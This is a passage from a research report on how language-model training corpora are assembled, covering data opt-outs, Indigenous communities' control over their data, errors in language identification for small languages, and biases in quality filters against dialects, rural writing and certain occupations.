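Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how obeying opt-outs affects language models. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational value, and excluded every site whose robots.txt file blocked any of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained two otherwise identical models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on 100 billion tokens from the full corpus and the other on 100 billion from the reduced corpus.

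Across ten standard tests, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the compliant model 42.8%. The compliant model's tiny lead comes from a single test, Winogrande, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the compliant model trails by 0.3 points. The full-corpus model barely beats guessing on three of the ten tests, so these averages could fail to show a modest loss from compliance, but they rule out a large one at this scale.

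The mix of text hardly changed either. Fan and colleagues sorted the pages by topic and format and found that the shares of news articles and of science and technology fell, while the share of personal blogs rose. A licence requirement has the opposite effect on blogs, since the openly licensed Common Pile has very few of them. But FineWeb-Edu's quality filter had already removed most informal writing, so the experiment cannot show what opt-outs would do to the unfiltered web.

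The compliant model did worse, however, on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to fool a model. The clearest loss was in medical knowledge. The team took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised the score on PubMedQA, a test drawn from biomedical research, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%.

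When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, the average on the ten tests and the scores on political and time-sensitive facts stayed about the same. The team attributes this to republication. Even in the compliant corpus, 0.27% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times page, down from 0.35%. A famous newspaper's reporting stays in the corpus after the newspaper opts out because other sites repeat it. Probably nobody has repeated the Shetland storm account, so the volunteer's file would remove it completely.

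### Why small languages lose less

Honouring opt-outs removed a larger share of English text than of text in other languages from the training data for Apertus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues cut English from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion, about 8%, and other languages from 47 trillion to 45 trillion, about 4%. The retention rate for other languages was therefore 1.04 times that for English, and their losses fell mainly on the European languages with the most text online. Licence rules, by contrast, give some support to the expectation that provenance rules hurt small languages most, as the shortage of Hindi in Common Corpus suggests.

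The default explains much of the difference, because an opt-out rule removes a site only if someone has opted out. Sites in small languages less often belong to the large publishers that have done so, so honouring opt-outs slightly raises these languages' share of the corpus.

The evidence is weaker for the smallest languages. The team checked only the million English and the million non-English domains with the most text, which are unlikely to include sites in languages with few speakers. Some of those sites may have opted out without being counted. A pooled figure of 4% could also hide a language whose only newspaper opted out, removing most of that language's written text. The newer platform defaults add another risk, because one company can withdraw thousands of Czech or Slovak sites in a month by changing a setting. On present evidence, opt-outs do not hurt small languages as a group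 more than larger ones, but they could still badly hurt a particular small language.

### Communities that choose to stay out

Some communities want their texts kept out of training data, though this report has so far counted missing texts as losses. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) set out four standards for data about or from Indigenous peoples: Collective Benefit, Authority to Control, Responsibility and Ethics. Authority to Control requires others to recognise Indigenous peoples' rights in such data and to strengthen their power to control it. The alliance wrote the principles in response to the open-data movement, whose own standards concern how easy it is to find and reuse data. On its website, the alliance objects that this emphasis on sharing ignores history and differences in power.

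Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The *Kaitiakitanga License* argues that open resources mostly benefit those with the means to exploit them, and that colonisation has limited Māori people's ability to do so. By simply opening up their data, it says, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

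In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) responded in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* on behalf of Papa Reo, the language project of the broadcaster Te Hiku. A passage reproduced in the Open University's *Cultural Case Study* puts the amount of Māori speech at 1,381 hours and infers that OpenAI scraped it. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2023), the group asks who gave developers access to Indigenous data, and who gave them the right to build on it and release the result.

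Robots.txt files and copyright licences can't resolve those questions, because they deal with the owners of sites or works. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* quotes a Māori speaker who calls individual ownership of data a European idea, because many people jointly hold a tribe's knowledge. The Māori newspapers in Common Corpus are old enough to pass a copyright check, but that check doesn't include consulting a tribe.

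Collective authority is hard to respect because someone has to exercise it and members disagree. A developer who wants to follow a community's wishes must first decide whom to ask. The Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that peoples without sovereignty over their data "will simply be re-colonised". But in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru also blames Māori who keep new vocabulary to themselves or charge for dictionaries, and regards automatic recognition of Māori speech as colonisation even when Māori build it, which would include Te Hiku's work.

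Noh's *Beyond copyright*, a proposal from South Korea, suggests giving AI companies a body to ask for permission. Artists would pool their rights in "cultural data trusts", which would bargain with the companies for all of them. Members would set the price, the permitted uses and the division of revenue. The proposal follows the example of a London project in which 15 British choirs jointly governed recordings of their singing, and Noh is helping to organise a Korean pilot with 50 artists. Unlike a robots.txt block, a trust can permit use on conditions. Other Korean institutions prefer openness. For example, the Asia Business Daily's *National Heritage Promotion Agency Unveils Results of "Traditional Folk Painting Data" Project* reports that a heritage agency planned to release its folk-painting data in full in the first half of 2026.

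### If outsiders are left to describe the group

Critics of withdrawal reply that a model will describe the group anyway, using what outsiders have written. This prediction is plausible, since the experiment by Fan and colleagues shows that a model can keep its general knowledge of current affairs after news publishers opt out, because the facts also appear elsewhere. Similarly, if every Shetlander opted out, the guidebooks and travel blogs would remain. But the experiment did not test the point in dispute, which is whether a model describes people less accurately or less fairly without their own words.

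The reply is less convincing as a reason to stay in the training data. Māori speech made up about 0.2% of Whisper's training audio. That was enough for the model to transcribe the language to some degree, but being included gave speakers no say over who used the model or for what. A group's own text may also be too small a share of a corpus to outweigh what others have written about the group.

Te Hiku has responded by building its own tools. According to The Spinoff, it trains its models only on material given with full consent, including around 1,000 hours of Māori speech, and contributors keep ownership. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes a plan to let smaller Indigenous communities do the same. Te Hiku's work shows that a community can withdraw from commercial training and still have language technology. But the critics have a point about commercial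 chatbots, since Te Hiku's tools do not help a schoolchild in London who asks one about Māori customs.

Conditional access would meet more of both concerns. For instance, a community could let a model learn its language but forbid using the model for surveillance, which Te Hiku's licence already prohibits. Current opt-outs rarely allow such conditions. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* argues that an owner must either accept every future use of a model or give up the benefits altogether. Until developers offer something in between, it is up to the community to weigh the risk of being described by outsiders, and that risk gives a developer no authority to overrule a refusal.

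## Identifying languages, and how small ones disappear

Licence checks and opt-outs rely on what a site's owner has declared, but most web pages don't declare their language, so developers use software to guess it from the text. A team building a Hausa corpus normally sees only pages the software has labelled as Hausa, so it misses any Hausa page with the wrong label, however good the page is.

### How an identifier works

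A language identifier uses short runs of characters, such as the "sto", "tor" and "orm" in "storm". It learns which runs are typical of each language from samples in known languages, then gives a new text a probability for every language on its list. The language with the highest probability becomes the label, and that probability is the confidence score that developers compare with their minimum, or threshold. More powerful identifiers exist, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) judged them too slow and expensive for the whole web in *FineWeb2*, which presents a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages.

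For a text *X*, the identifier picks the language *ℓ* with the largest value of P(*X* | *ℓ*) × P(*ℓ*), where the first factor measures how well the text fits the language and the second is how common the language is assumed to be. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, give an invented example in which the second factor outweighs the first. English makes up 40% of all texts and a rare language one in a million, and a particular text is 100 times more likely in the rare language (10⁻² against 10⁻⁴). English still scores 4 × 10⁻⁵ and the rare language 10⁻⁸, so the identifier labels the text English. Developers can reduce this bias by training the identifier on similar amounts of text in every language, but it then mislabels some other text as rare languages.

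### Unlisted, absorbed or mixed

An identifier can only label text as a language on its list. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and commercial systems reliably identify a few hundred of them in writing. Louisiana Creole has a few thousand speakers and an active revival movement on Facebook and Discord, but none of the leading identifiers includes it. When Dent and colleagues entered a sentence of it into Google Translate, the program labeled it Bambara, a West African language. Identifiers can also mislabel a language they include when it is written in a script they weren't trained on. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) had trained their identifier on Kazakh and Kyrgyz only in Cyrillic script, and most of their "Uyghur" corpus was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script.

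An identifier can still mistake a small language on its list for a larger one that resembles it. Nigerian Pidgin shares so much vocabulary with English that identifiers mistake each for the other. They can also mistake more distant languages for English. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) used a program to remove stray English lines from *CommonLID*, a test set of web text labelled by people who know the languages. They had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Scottish Gaelic, Irish, Shona and Southern Sotho because the program mistook too many genuine lines for English. Identifiers also do worse on non-standard English than on standard English.

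Like the Shetland account, text that mixes two languages may miss the threshold for both. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) needed unmixed text for an experiment, so its pipeline dropped sentences with a confidence below 0.70 and checked the rest word by word. For Indonesian, it filtered out about 48 million mixed sentences and collected 64 million unmixed ones.

Mixing is also hard to tell from borrowing. *Loanword or Switch?* (2026) examined comments and reviews from Kazakhstan. A crude rule that looked for both Kazakh and Russian letters flagged 27,628 Telegram messages as mixed, but manual checking found real switching in only 460. Much of the rest was Kazakh with Russian loanwords. A better classifier labelled 33,695 documents in the wider collection as Kazakh and 16,364 as mixed. If those labels are right, a developer who kept only unmixed text would lose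 about a third of the documents containing Kazakh. *MixLID* (2026) instead labels each word separately, so a page need not be assigned a single language.

Caswell and colleagues labelled the language of each sentence, treated the most common label as the page's language, and dropped sentences with a different label. This rule would keep the English narration in the Shetland storm account and might well drop the dialogue.

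### When nearly every label is wrong

Suppose that 1 web page in 100,000 is in a certain language. An identifier finds all of these pages, but it also gives the same label to 1 in 1,000 of all other pages. In a crawl of 100 million pages, the result is:

| | Pages in the crawl | Pages labelled as the language |
|---|---|---|
| Really in the language | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In any other language | 99,999,000 | 99,999 |

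Only about 1% of the pages labelled as being in the language are actually in it. An ordinary test would not reveal this, because test sets usually hold similar amounts of each language. If half the test pages were in this language, 99.9% of the same identifier's labels for it would be right. The share of correct labels is *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*), where *x* is the language's share of the web, *r* is the share of its pages that the identifier finds, and *f* is the share of other pages that it wrongly includes. For most labels to be right, *f* has to be smaller than about *x*.

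Caswell and colleagues applied an identifier for 224 languages to about 100 billion web pages. The identifier had scored above 96 out of 100 on clean test text, but when people who knew the languages checked samples from the crawl, they found that for the median language, only 5.5% of the sentences labeled as that language were actually in it. Half the Oromo corpus was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because letter sequences such as "essa" are common in Oromo. Most of the Chechen corpus was Russian with a space between every letter.

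Corpora that developers were already using had similar faults. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers read up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. Fifteen of the samples contained no correct sentences. In mC4, one of the five datasets, 16.0% of sentences were in the wrong language if every language counts equally, but only 2.3% if languages are weighted by size. The worst errors were in languages that supplied little of the text, so a spot check of the whole corpus would have looked reassuring.

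### Why the clean-up removes real text

Developers usually clean such a corpus with word lists. One rule keeps a sentence if at least a fifth of its words are on a list for the language. Another keeps any sentence with at least one word that sets the language apart, such as "wetin" in Nigerian Pidgin.

In the invented example, suppose a word list keeps 90% of the real pages and only 1% of the wrong ones. That leaves 900 real pages and 1,000 wrong ones, so more than half the corpus is still wrong. A second filter, equally good and independent of the first, leaves 810 real pages and 10 wrong ones. The corpus is now almost entirely real, but 19% of the real pages are gone. Pages with slang, new spellings or many loanwords are probably the most likely to be lost, since fewer of their words are on the list.

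Actual results vary widely by language. For Zhuang, a language of southern China, the first rule raised the correct share in Caswell and colleagues' corpus from 1% to 59%, but also rejected 14% of genuine test sentences. For Chuvash, spoken in Russia, it rejected 57% of genuine test sentences and left the corpus no cleaner. The test sentences were clean, so the rule may have rejected a larger share of everyday writing.

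Penedo and colleagues count a word as distinctive if at least 85% of its uses, across all the languages in their reference texts, are in one language. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents had no distinctive word, and for these languages they removed such documents. The Nigerian Pidgin list proved too strict, so they readmitted pages whose web addresses contained terms like "naija" or "pidgin". Here provenance rescued text that a filter based on wording had rejected. Native speakers then checked 2,000 documents in each of three languages:

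| Language | Correct before filtering | Correct after | Real documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

Moroccan Arabic lost more than a tenth of its real documents, and the corpus that remained was still 96% wrong.

The word lists used for filtering can themselves be contaminated. At one stage the pipeline produced two terabytes of "Dagbani", a language with about a million native speakers, and most of it was English and German. A filter that looks for common Dagbani words missed the error because its list, taken from the Dagbani Wikipedia, included English words. Editors of small Wikipedias often copy English articles to translate later. With a corrected list, the filter removed more than 99% of the text.

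The text that survives in small languages comes from a narrow range of sources. FineWeb2 has 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. One reason is that little else is online. Another is that for many languages the only clean text for training a language identifier is a Bible translation, and an identifier trained on scripture is better at recognising scripture than forum posts. Such a corpus may contain very little that the language's speakers wrote to one another, while machine translations into the right language would pass all these checks.

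### What newer identifiers changed

GlotLID, an open language identifier from 2023, covers about 1,880 languages, while the one used for the original English FineWeb covers 176. GlotLID treats each script of a language separately. It also has labels for garbled files, which earlier programs would mistake for text in some small language.

These changes help, but ordinary web text is still hard to identify. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had volunteers label 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, then tested eight identifiers on them. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that falls both when a program misses text in a language and when it includes text that doesn't belong. GlotLID scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences across the languages it covers, but 68.6 on the web lines, where most of the others scored in the 60s or lower. Real performance may be worse, because existing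 identifiers helped choose the pages for the volunteers, so text that every identifier misses had little chance of being included.

False alarms are now much rarer. Across several test sets combined, GlotLID wrongly applied a given label to about 6 texts in 100,000 on average. For the invented language above, that rate would still produce about six wrong pages for every right one.

General chatbots can't easily replace dedicated language identifiers. On African languages, OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, scored 66.6, compared with 90.6 for GlotLID. On 76 widely supported languages, their scores differed by less than two points.

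Dent and colleagues suggest using context instead of treating every text as if it could come from anywhere. If a post comes from a group where half the messages are in the rare language in their example, the odds favor that language over English by a hundred to one. Older identifiers accepted hints such as the ending of a web address, but those most pipelines now use can't easily do so.

### African languages in Common Crawl

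Africa has more than 2,000 languages. Common Crawl's labels include 28 of them and assign 0.057% of its pages to African languages, according to *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (October 2026), a report from the Data Science for Social Impact laboratory at the University of Pretoria. The project aims to build datasets and models for 40 African languages. Its team attributes the shortage to text that is mislabelled, has not been crawled or was never online, and each problem needs a different remedy.

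If a program labels a Hausa page as Arabic or a Chichewa forum post as English, the text is still in the archive, and a better identifier can recover it without new crawling. The figure of 0.057% is based on such labels, so the real share may be higher.

To help Common Crawl find text it had not yet crawled, 85 contributors in 19 countries suggested 700 web addresses in 34 languages as starting points. Its late-2025 crawl then added 343,000 pages in African languages, and the number of African domains grew 38-fold. The number of pages rose by 279% in Setswana and 160% in Luganda. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes to the crawl may have contributed, but such large increases in a single crawl suggest that a crawler could reach much of the missing text.

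The team then took a shortlist of 892,000 pages from the crawl and kept only those on which GlotLID and AfroLID, an identifier for African languages, agreed. That left 109,062, or 12%. The rule guards against the many wrong labels, but it also rejects a genuine page if either program mislabels it. AfroLID scored only 43.5 on the *CommonLID* web lines in languages it covers, so some of the 783,000 rejected pages were presumably genuine.

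Adding open collections, including FineWeb2, brought the total to about 26.6 million documents. The team removed roughly 9 million as too short and 1 million as exact copies. The remaining documents contain 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. Afrikaans and Swahili account for about half of the tokens, while 173 languages have under a million each. The collection is less than a thousandth of the text used to train *JoyAI-LLM Flash*.

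Neither remedy helps with text that was never online. Somebody has to scan, type or record it first, and *AfirkaLLM Part 1* does not estimate how much of this text exists.

The shortage extends well beyond Africa. In August 2026 the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* compared each language's number of speakers with its number of web addresses. English has nearly half of all addresses, while languages spoken mainly in poorer countries have few, including some with hundreds of millions of speakers. The bank infers that AI serves those speakers less well. That is likely, but the comparison measures the supply of text and does not test any model's answers. Caswell and colleagues distrust statistics on the web's languages because the figures probably come from faulty language identifiers, which make a language look rarer than it is when they mislabel its pages.

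### Rules made for English

A page with the right label still has to pass the quality rules, and developers wrote many of these for English. A limit on average word length set for English doesn't suit Chinese, whose words have fewer characters, or German, whose words have more. Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so even counting them takes special software. Another common rule catches gibberish by requiring at least two stop words, which are very frequent words such as "the". An English list would reject good German pages, so German needs its own list, with "der", "die" and "das" in place of "the". A rule that lines should end in punctuation works badly for Thai, which seldom uses full stops.

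Penedo and colleagues tried FineWeb's English cut-offs on nine languages. In two of the three groups of rules, the cut-offs either removed more than 75% of the text in at least one language or removed nothing. The team therefore trained 207 small models to compare ways of adapting the cut-offs. One method that did well keeps the proportion removed the same across languages. If an English limit on word length rejects 2% of English Wikipedia, the German limit is set to reject 2% of German Wikipedia.

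Another method sets each cut-off so that it rejects a tenth of the language's Wikipedia. The team chose this method for one group of rules, which removed about 40% of web text on average. These rules adapt to the language, but their standard for every page still comes from an encyclopedia.

Identifiers' confidence thresholds need the same treatment. Earlier corpora used one threshold for all languages, 0.7 in the case of mC4. Penedo and colleagues' measurements with GlotLID show how unevenly such a threshold would fall:

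| Label | Documents removed at a threshold of about 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Arabic | 3% |
| Turkish | 5% |
| Hindi | 20–25% |
| Telugu | 25% |
| Swahili | over 70% |

Not all of the discarded text is a loss, since many documents labelled as Swahili are not Swahili. Models trained on Swahili improved when the team removed the 64% of documents with the least certain labels. The team sets each language's threshold one standard deviation below its median confidence, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. The threshold is 0.3 for Swahili, 0.68 for Hindi and 0.88 for Arabic. The Hindi threshold discards over a fifth of the documents, although the Hindi models did slightly better when the team discarded only 5–10%.

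Models trained on FineWeb2 beat those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of the 14 languages tested. Some corpora that specialists built for a single language did even better. Most of the other languages have too few good tests, and often too little text, for researchers to tell whether the adapted rules help.

### One quality classifier per language

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, went beyond filtering rules and trained a separate quality classifier for each language. The positive examples were exam questions, instructions with answers, and conversations with chatbots, and the negative examples were random FineWeb2 pages. The developer then keeps the highest-scoring pages, for instance the top 10%.

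With this selection, one-billion-parameter models matched the MMLU score of models trained on ordinary FineWeb2 text while using as little as 15% of the training tokens. The approved examples included translated MMLU questions, so the classifier partly favored text that resembles the test. Scores on other tests also rose, which suggests that this overlap does not explain the whole gain.

Messmer and colleagues ran their multilingual experiments on Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish. Their main chart of MMLU results averages only the first three. They released filtered text in 20 languages, 15 of which they had not tested in this way. None of the 20 is an indigenous language of sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia; even Hindi is missing. They stopped at 20 because the number of documents drops quickly after the largest languages, and a strict filter would leave too little to train on.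 In any of the 173 African languages with under a million tokens, keeping the best tenth would leave less text than a long novel.

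## Scoring text by its likeness to approved writing

Messmer and colleagues trained classifiers on examples of approved and ordinary text, a method developers had already used on English. Nobody has to write down what makes a text good. The classifiers learn only from these examples, so whoever chooses the examples largely decides whose pages stay in the training data.

### From reference corpus to score

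The filter for GPT-3 is the best-documented early case. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) took their positive examples from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their negative examples were raw pages from Common Crawl. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that 1% of the domains in an open copy of WebText supply 75% of the documents, and that the BBC and the Guardian supply the most.

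The classifier counts the words on a page, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds up the results. Words that are relatively common in the approved texts tend to get positive weights in training, and words more typical of raw web pages tend to get negative ones. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then turns the total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a newspaper's report on the Shetland storm has a total of 2.2. Since e⁻²·² is about 0.11, the report scores 1/1.11, or 0.90. The fisherman's own account, with its dialect and its "I" and "we", has a total of −2.2 and scores 0.10. (Both totals are invented.)

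Brown and colleagues then made the selection partly random. For each page, their software drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − score. NumPy's version of the distribution starts at zero, so the chance of keeping a page is (2 − score)⁻ᵅ. A larger α makes the filter stricter. The team chose α = 9 to match the scores that the classifier gave to WebText, while still letting in some pages unlike the approved ones. *The Pile* (2021) used the same rule with α = 3, which yielded the amount of text its makers needed.

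| Score | Chance of being kept, GPT-3 (α = 9) | Chance of being kept, the Pile (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 15% |

Under GPT-3's rule, the newspaper's report is about 140 times as likely to be kept as the fisherman's account, compared with about five times under the Pile's rule. Gao (2021) reports in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* that the Pile's filter kept about 24% of pages overall, while GPT-3's kept about 1.3%.

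Many newer filters use a fixed cut-off. The developer scores a sample of pages, finds the score that separates the top *k*% from the rest, and drops every page below it. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) describes DCLM's filter, which keeps the top 10%. The filter's positive examples are answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and a set of instructions and answers written largely by language models. Such a rule drops an account that scores 0.10 unless nearly every other page scores even lower.

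### Perplexity and marks for educational value

A perplexity filter needs no negative examples. *CCNet* (2019) trained a small language model for each of 48 languages on that language's Wikipedia, then measured how badly the model predicted each web page. If the model gives the *N* words of a page the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the page's perplexity is the *N*th root of 1/(*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ). A page on which every word had a probability of 1 in 100 would have a perplexity of 100. If one word in ten were instead a dialect spelling with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity would be about 200. *CCNet* sorts the pages of each language from lowest to highest perplexity into three equal groups called head, middle and tail, and developers can keep the head, or the head and the middle.

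In a third design, a language model rates pages for quality. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used Meta's Llama 3 to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running Llama on every page would have cost too much, so a small classifier trained to imitate its ratings scored them all. The pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens. This filtering raised the scores of models trained on the data from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC.

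*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reproduces most of the instructions that Llama received and changes them only by naming the language. A page earns one point if it has some basic information relevant to education, even if it also has advertisements. To earn the third point, it must introduce "key concepts relevant to school curricula". The storm account might get one point for its information about weather or boats. It would fail because it isn't a lesson, which has little to do with how well the fisherman writes.

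Llama's marks are also open to dispute. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, people following the same instructions marked pages 0.77 points lower than Llama on average. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers picked pages whose scores changed most when rewritten in Wikipedia's style. But the rewriting raised average scores in all 26 subject areas examined, which suggests that the classifier gives higher scores to an encyclopedic style whatever the topic.

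Some recent filters assess text on several criteria. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) scores pages separately for factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure, and keeps only those above the median on all three. *Gaperon* (2025), on models for French and English, includes correct grammar among its criteria and combines the resulting labels with *CCNet*'s three groups.

### Which school newspapers pass

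To find out whose writing the GPT-3 filter favours, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. This gave them one kind of text written by many sorts of people. OpenAI had not released its filter, so they rebuilt it from the published description. Their copy correctly distinguished approved text from raw web text 91.7% of the time.

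They matched 968 of the schools to official statistics and estimated how much each characteristic changed a school's average score when the others stayed the same:

| Difference between schools | Change in average score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| Ten percentage points more college graduates among local adults | +0.6 |
| Local homes worth twice as much | +1.0 |
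| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. A school in a fully urban county might have four times as many students as one in a fully rural county, nearby homes worth four times as much, and a local share of graduates 30 points higher. The estimates would put its average score about 12 points above the rural school's. Under GPT-3's rule, raising one article's score from 0.30 to 0.42 would nearly double its chance of being kept, from 0.8% to 1.6%.

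Together these characteristics explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and the calculation leaves out topic. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. Some of the gap between rich and poor areas could therefore come from what students write about rather than how they write, but either way the filter would remove more of the rural school's articles.

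The sample is also limited to schools that used a particular website template and had at least 100 articles online, which probably leaves out the poorest schools. Gururangan and colleagues measured only scores and did not train a language model, so their results do not show that GPT-3 serves rural students worse.

The filter's scores also matched poorly with other standards of good writing. The filter gave much the same scores to 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. On 12,100 essays from an English examination for foreign students, the scores depended far more on the essay question than on the examiners' marks. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 69 points higher than essays on group travel, after allowing for the marks. The gap between essays with high marks and those with low marks was under 8 points. Pulitzer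 Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below prize-winning non-fiction and below amateur fan fiction.

Developers use "quality" as a general term, but these results show that this filter's scores mostly reflect subject and genre. The filter works by counting words, so it would be unfair to expect it to check facts or judge poetry.

### Ten million self-descriptions

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covered far more of the web than school newspapers by using the pages on which website owners describe themselves. It took 10.3 million sites with an "about" page from 24 Common Crawl snapshots and paired each "about" page with another page from the same site. Software sorted the sites into 50 topics, separated individuals from organisations, picked out statements such as "I am a designer", and assigned a country to 6.5 million of the sites.

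They then ran ten filters on the paired pages: four classifiers with different reference corpora, a Wikipedia perplexity filter, a set of fixed rules from the developers of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and four language identifiers. For the five filters that score likeness to approved text, they simulated a strict version that kept only the top 10% of pages and a lenient version that removed only the bottom 10%. A filter indifferent to topic and occupation would show about 10% in every cell of this table:

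| Reference corpus | Topic kept most (strict) | Topic removed most (lenient) | Role kept most (strict) | Role removed most (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | News, media (27%) | Homes (21%) | Correspondent (38%) | Home inspector (33%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News, media (32%) | Real estate (20%) | Game developer (43%) | Home inspector (31%) |
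| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News, media (28%) | Blogs (21%) | Correspondent (32%) | Quilter (25%) |
| Wikipedia | Research, university (26%) | Cleaning services (22%) | Laureate (35%) | Wedding planner (21%) |
| Wikipedia, by perplexity | Law (24%) | Women's fashion (24%) | Law clerk (30%) | Jewellery designer (17%) |

The pages each filter keeps closely reflect its reference corpus. Reddit users share news and talk about software, so a filter based on their links keeps the pages of journalists and game developers. The Wikipedia classifier keeps the pages of sopranos, conductors and composers, and removes about a fifth of the pages of dental assistants and of people who describe themselves as "momma" or "mama". Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five filters. Pages that used more of their owner's job vocabulary tended to score higher if the filter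 already favoured that job, but not if it disfavoured the job.

Gopher's rules check length, repetition, symbols and the presence of common English words, without comparing pages to a reference corpus. They still removed 47% of pages from fashion sites and 19% from law sites, a relative retention of 0.65. Many of the pages on shopping sites were product lists or mainly pictures. Blogs were among the topics these rules removed least, although several of the classifiers gave them low scores.

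The regional differences were smaller. Gopher's rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 30% from Southern Asia, compared with 26% from Northern Europe and Northern America. Regional gaps were larger with language identifiers. The identifier CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, often because the page mixed English with another language or contained many local names. After allowing for topic and length, Asian pages still got the lowest scores from every identifier. A country's wealth made no significant difference to its pages' scores.

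Nearly every filter removed more of the organisations' pages than of the individuals', even within the same topic, partly because the organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. The team had expected the opposite, because organisations have editors to polish their text. Unlike licence rules, filters of this kind do not simply favour institutions over ordinary people, since a person who writes long prose about a favoured subject does well.

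The audit starts from pages that one language identifier had accepted as English, so it misses people whose pages had already been excluded. It also tests each filter alone, while real pipelines use several in a row.

### African American Language

African American Language (AAL) is the family of English varieties spoken by many Black Americans, with its own consistent grammar. "He be driving", for example, means that he drives habitually. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched twelve English training corpora for it, with a classifier that estimates from a text's wording whether it is AAL. These are some of the shares they found:

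| Corpus | Documents labelled as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu is what remains of FineWeb after the educational filter, so comparing AAL's share of each corpus roughly measures the filter's effect. The share fell to about a thirtieth of its original level, a relative retention of about 0.03. DCLM-baseline is the top tenth of a corpus that reproduces RefinedWeb's filtering, and comparing it with RefinedWeb gives a relative retention of about 0.1.

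Both figures probably overstate the loss of real AAL, because the labels are often wrong. Three AAL speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts labelled as AAL in C4, an older web corpus. At every level of classifier confidence, they found AAL features in fewer than half of the texts. Many of the other texts were search terms and lists of rappers' names, which a quality filter should remove.

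In a second test, Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on 235,490 AAL texts from RedPajama-v2 and the same number in White Mainstream English, their term for the variety typically used in American schools and newspapers. Thirteen of the filters gave AAL lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia, which contains very little AAL. A possible reason is that much of the AAL on the web concerns music, and Lucy and colleagues found that Wikipedia classifiers favour pages about music. If so, these filters keep AAL because of its subject, and AAL posts about other subjects, such as a broken boiler, would not benefit.

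The team also tested the filters on African American Language (AAL) from three sources: conversation transcripts, song lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. This is encouraging for everyday speech, but such transcripts are rare online.

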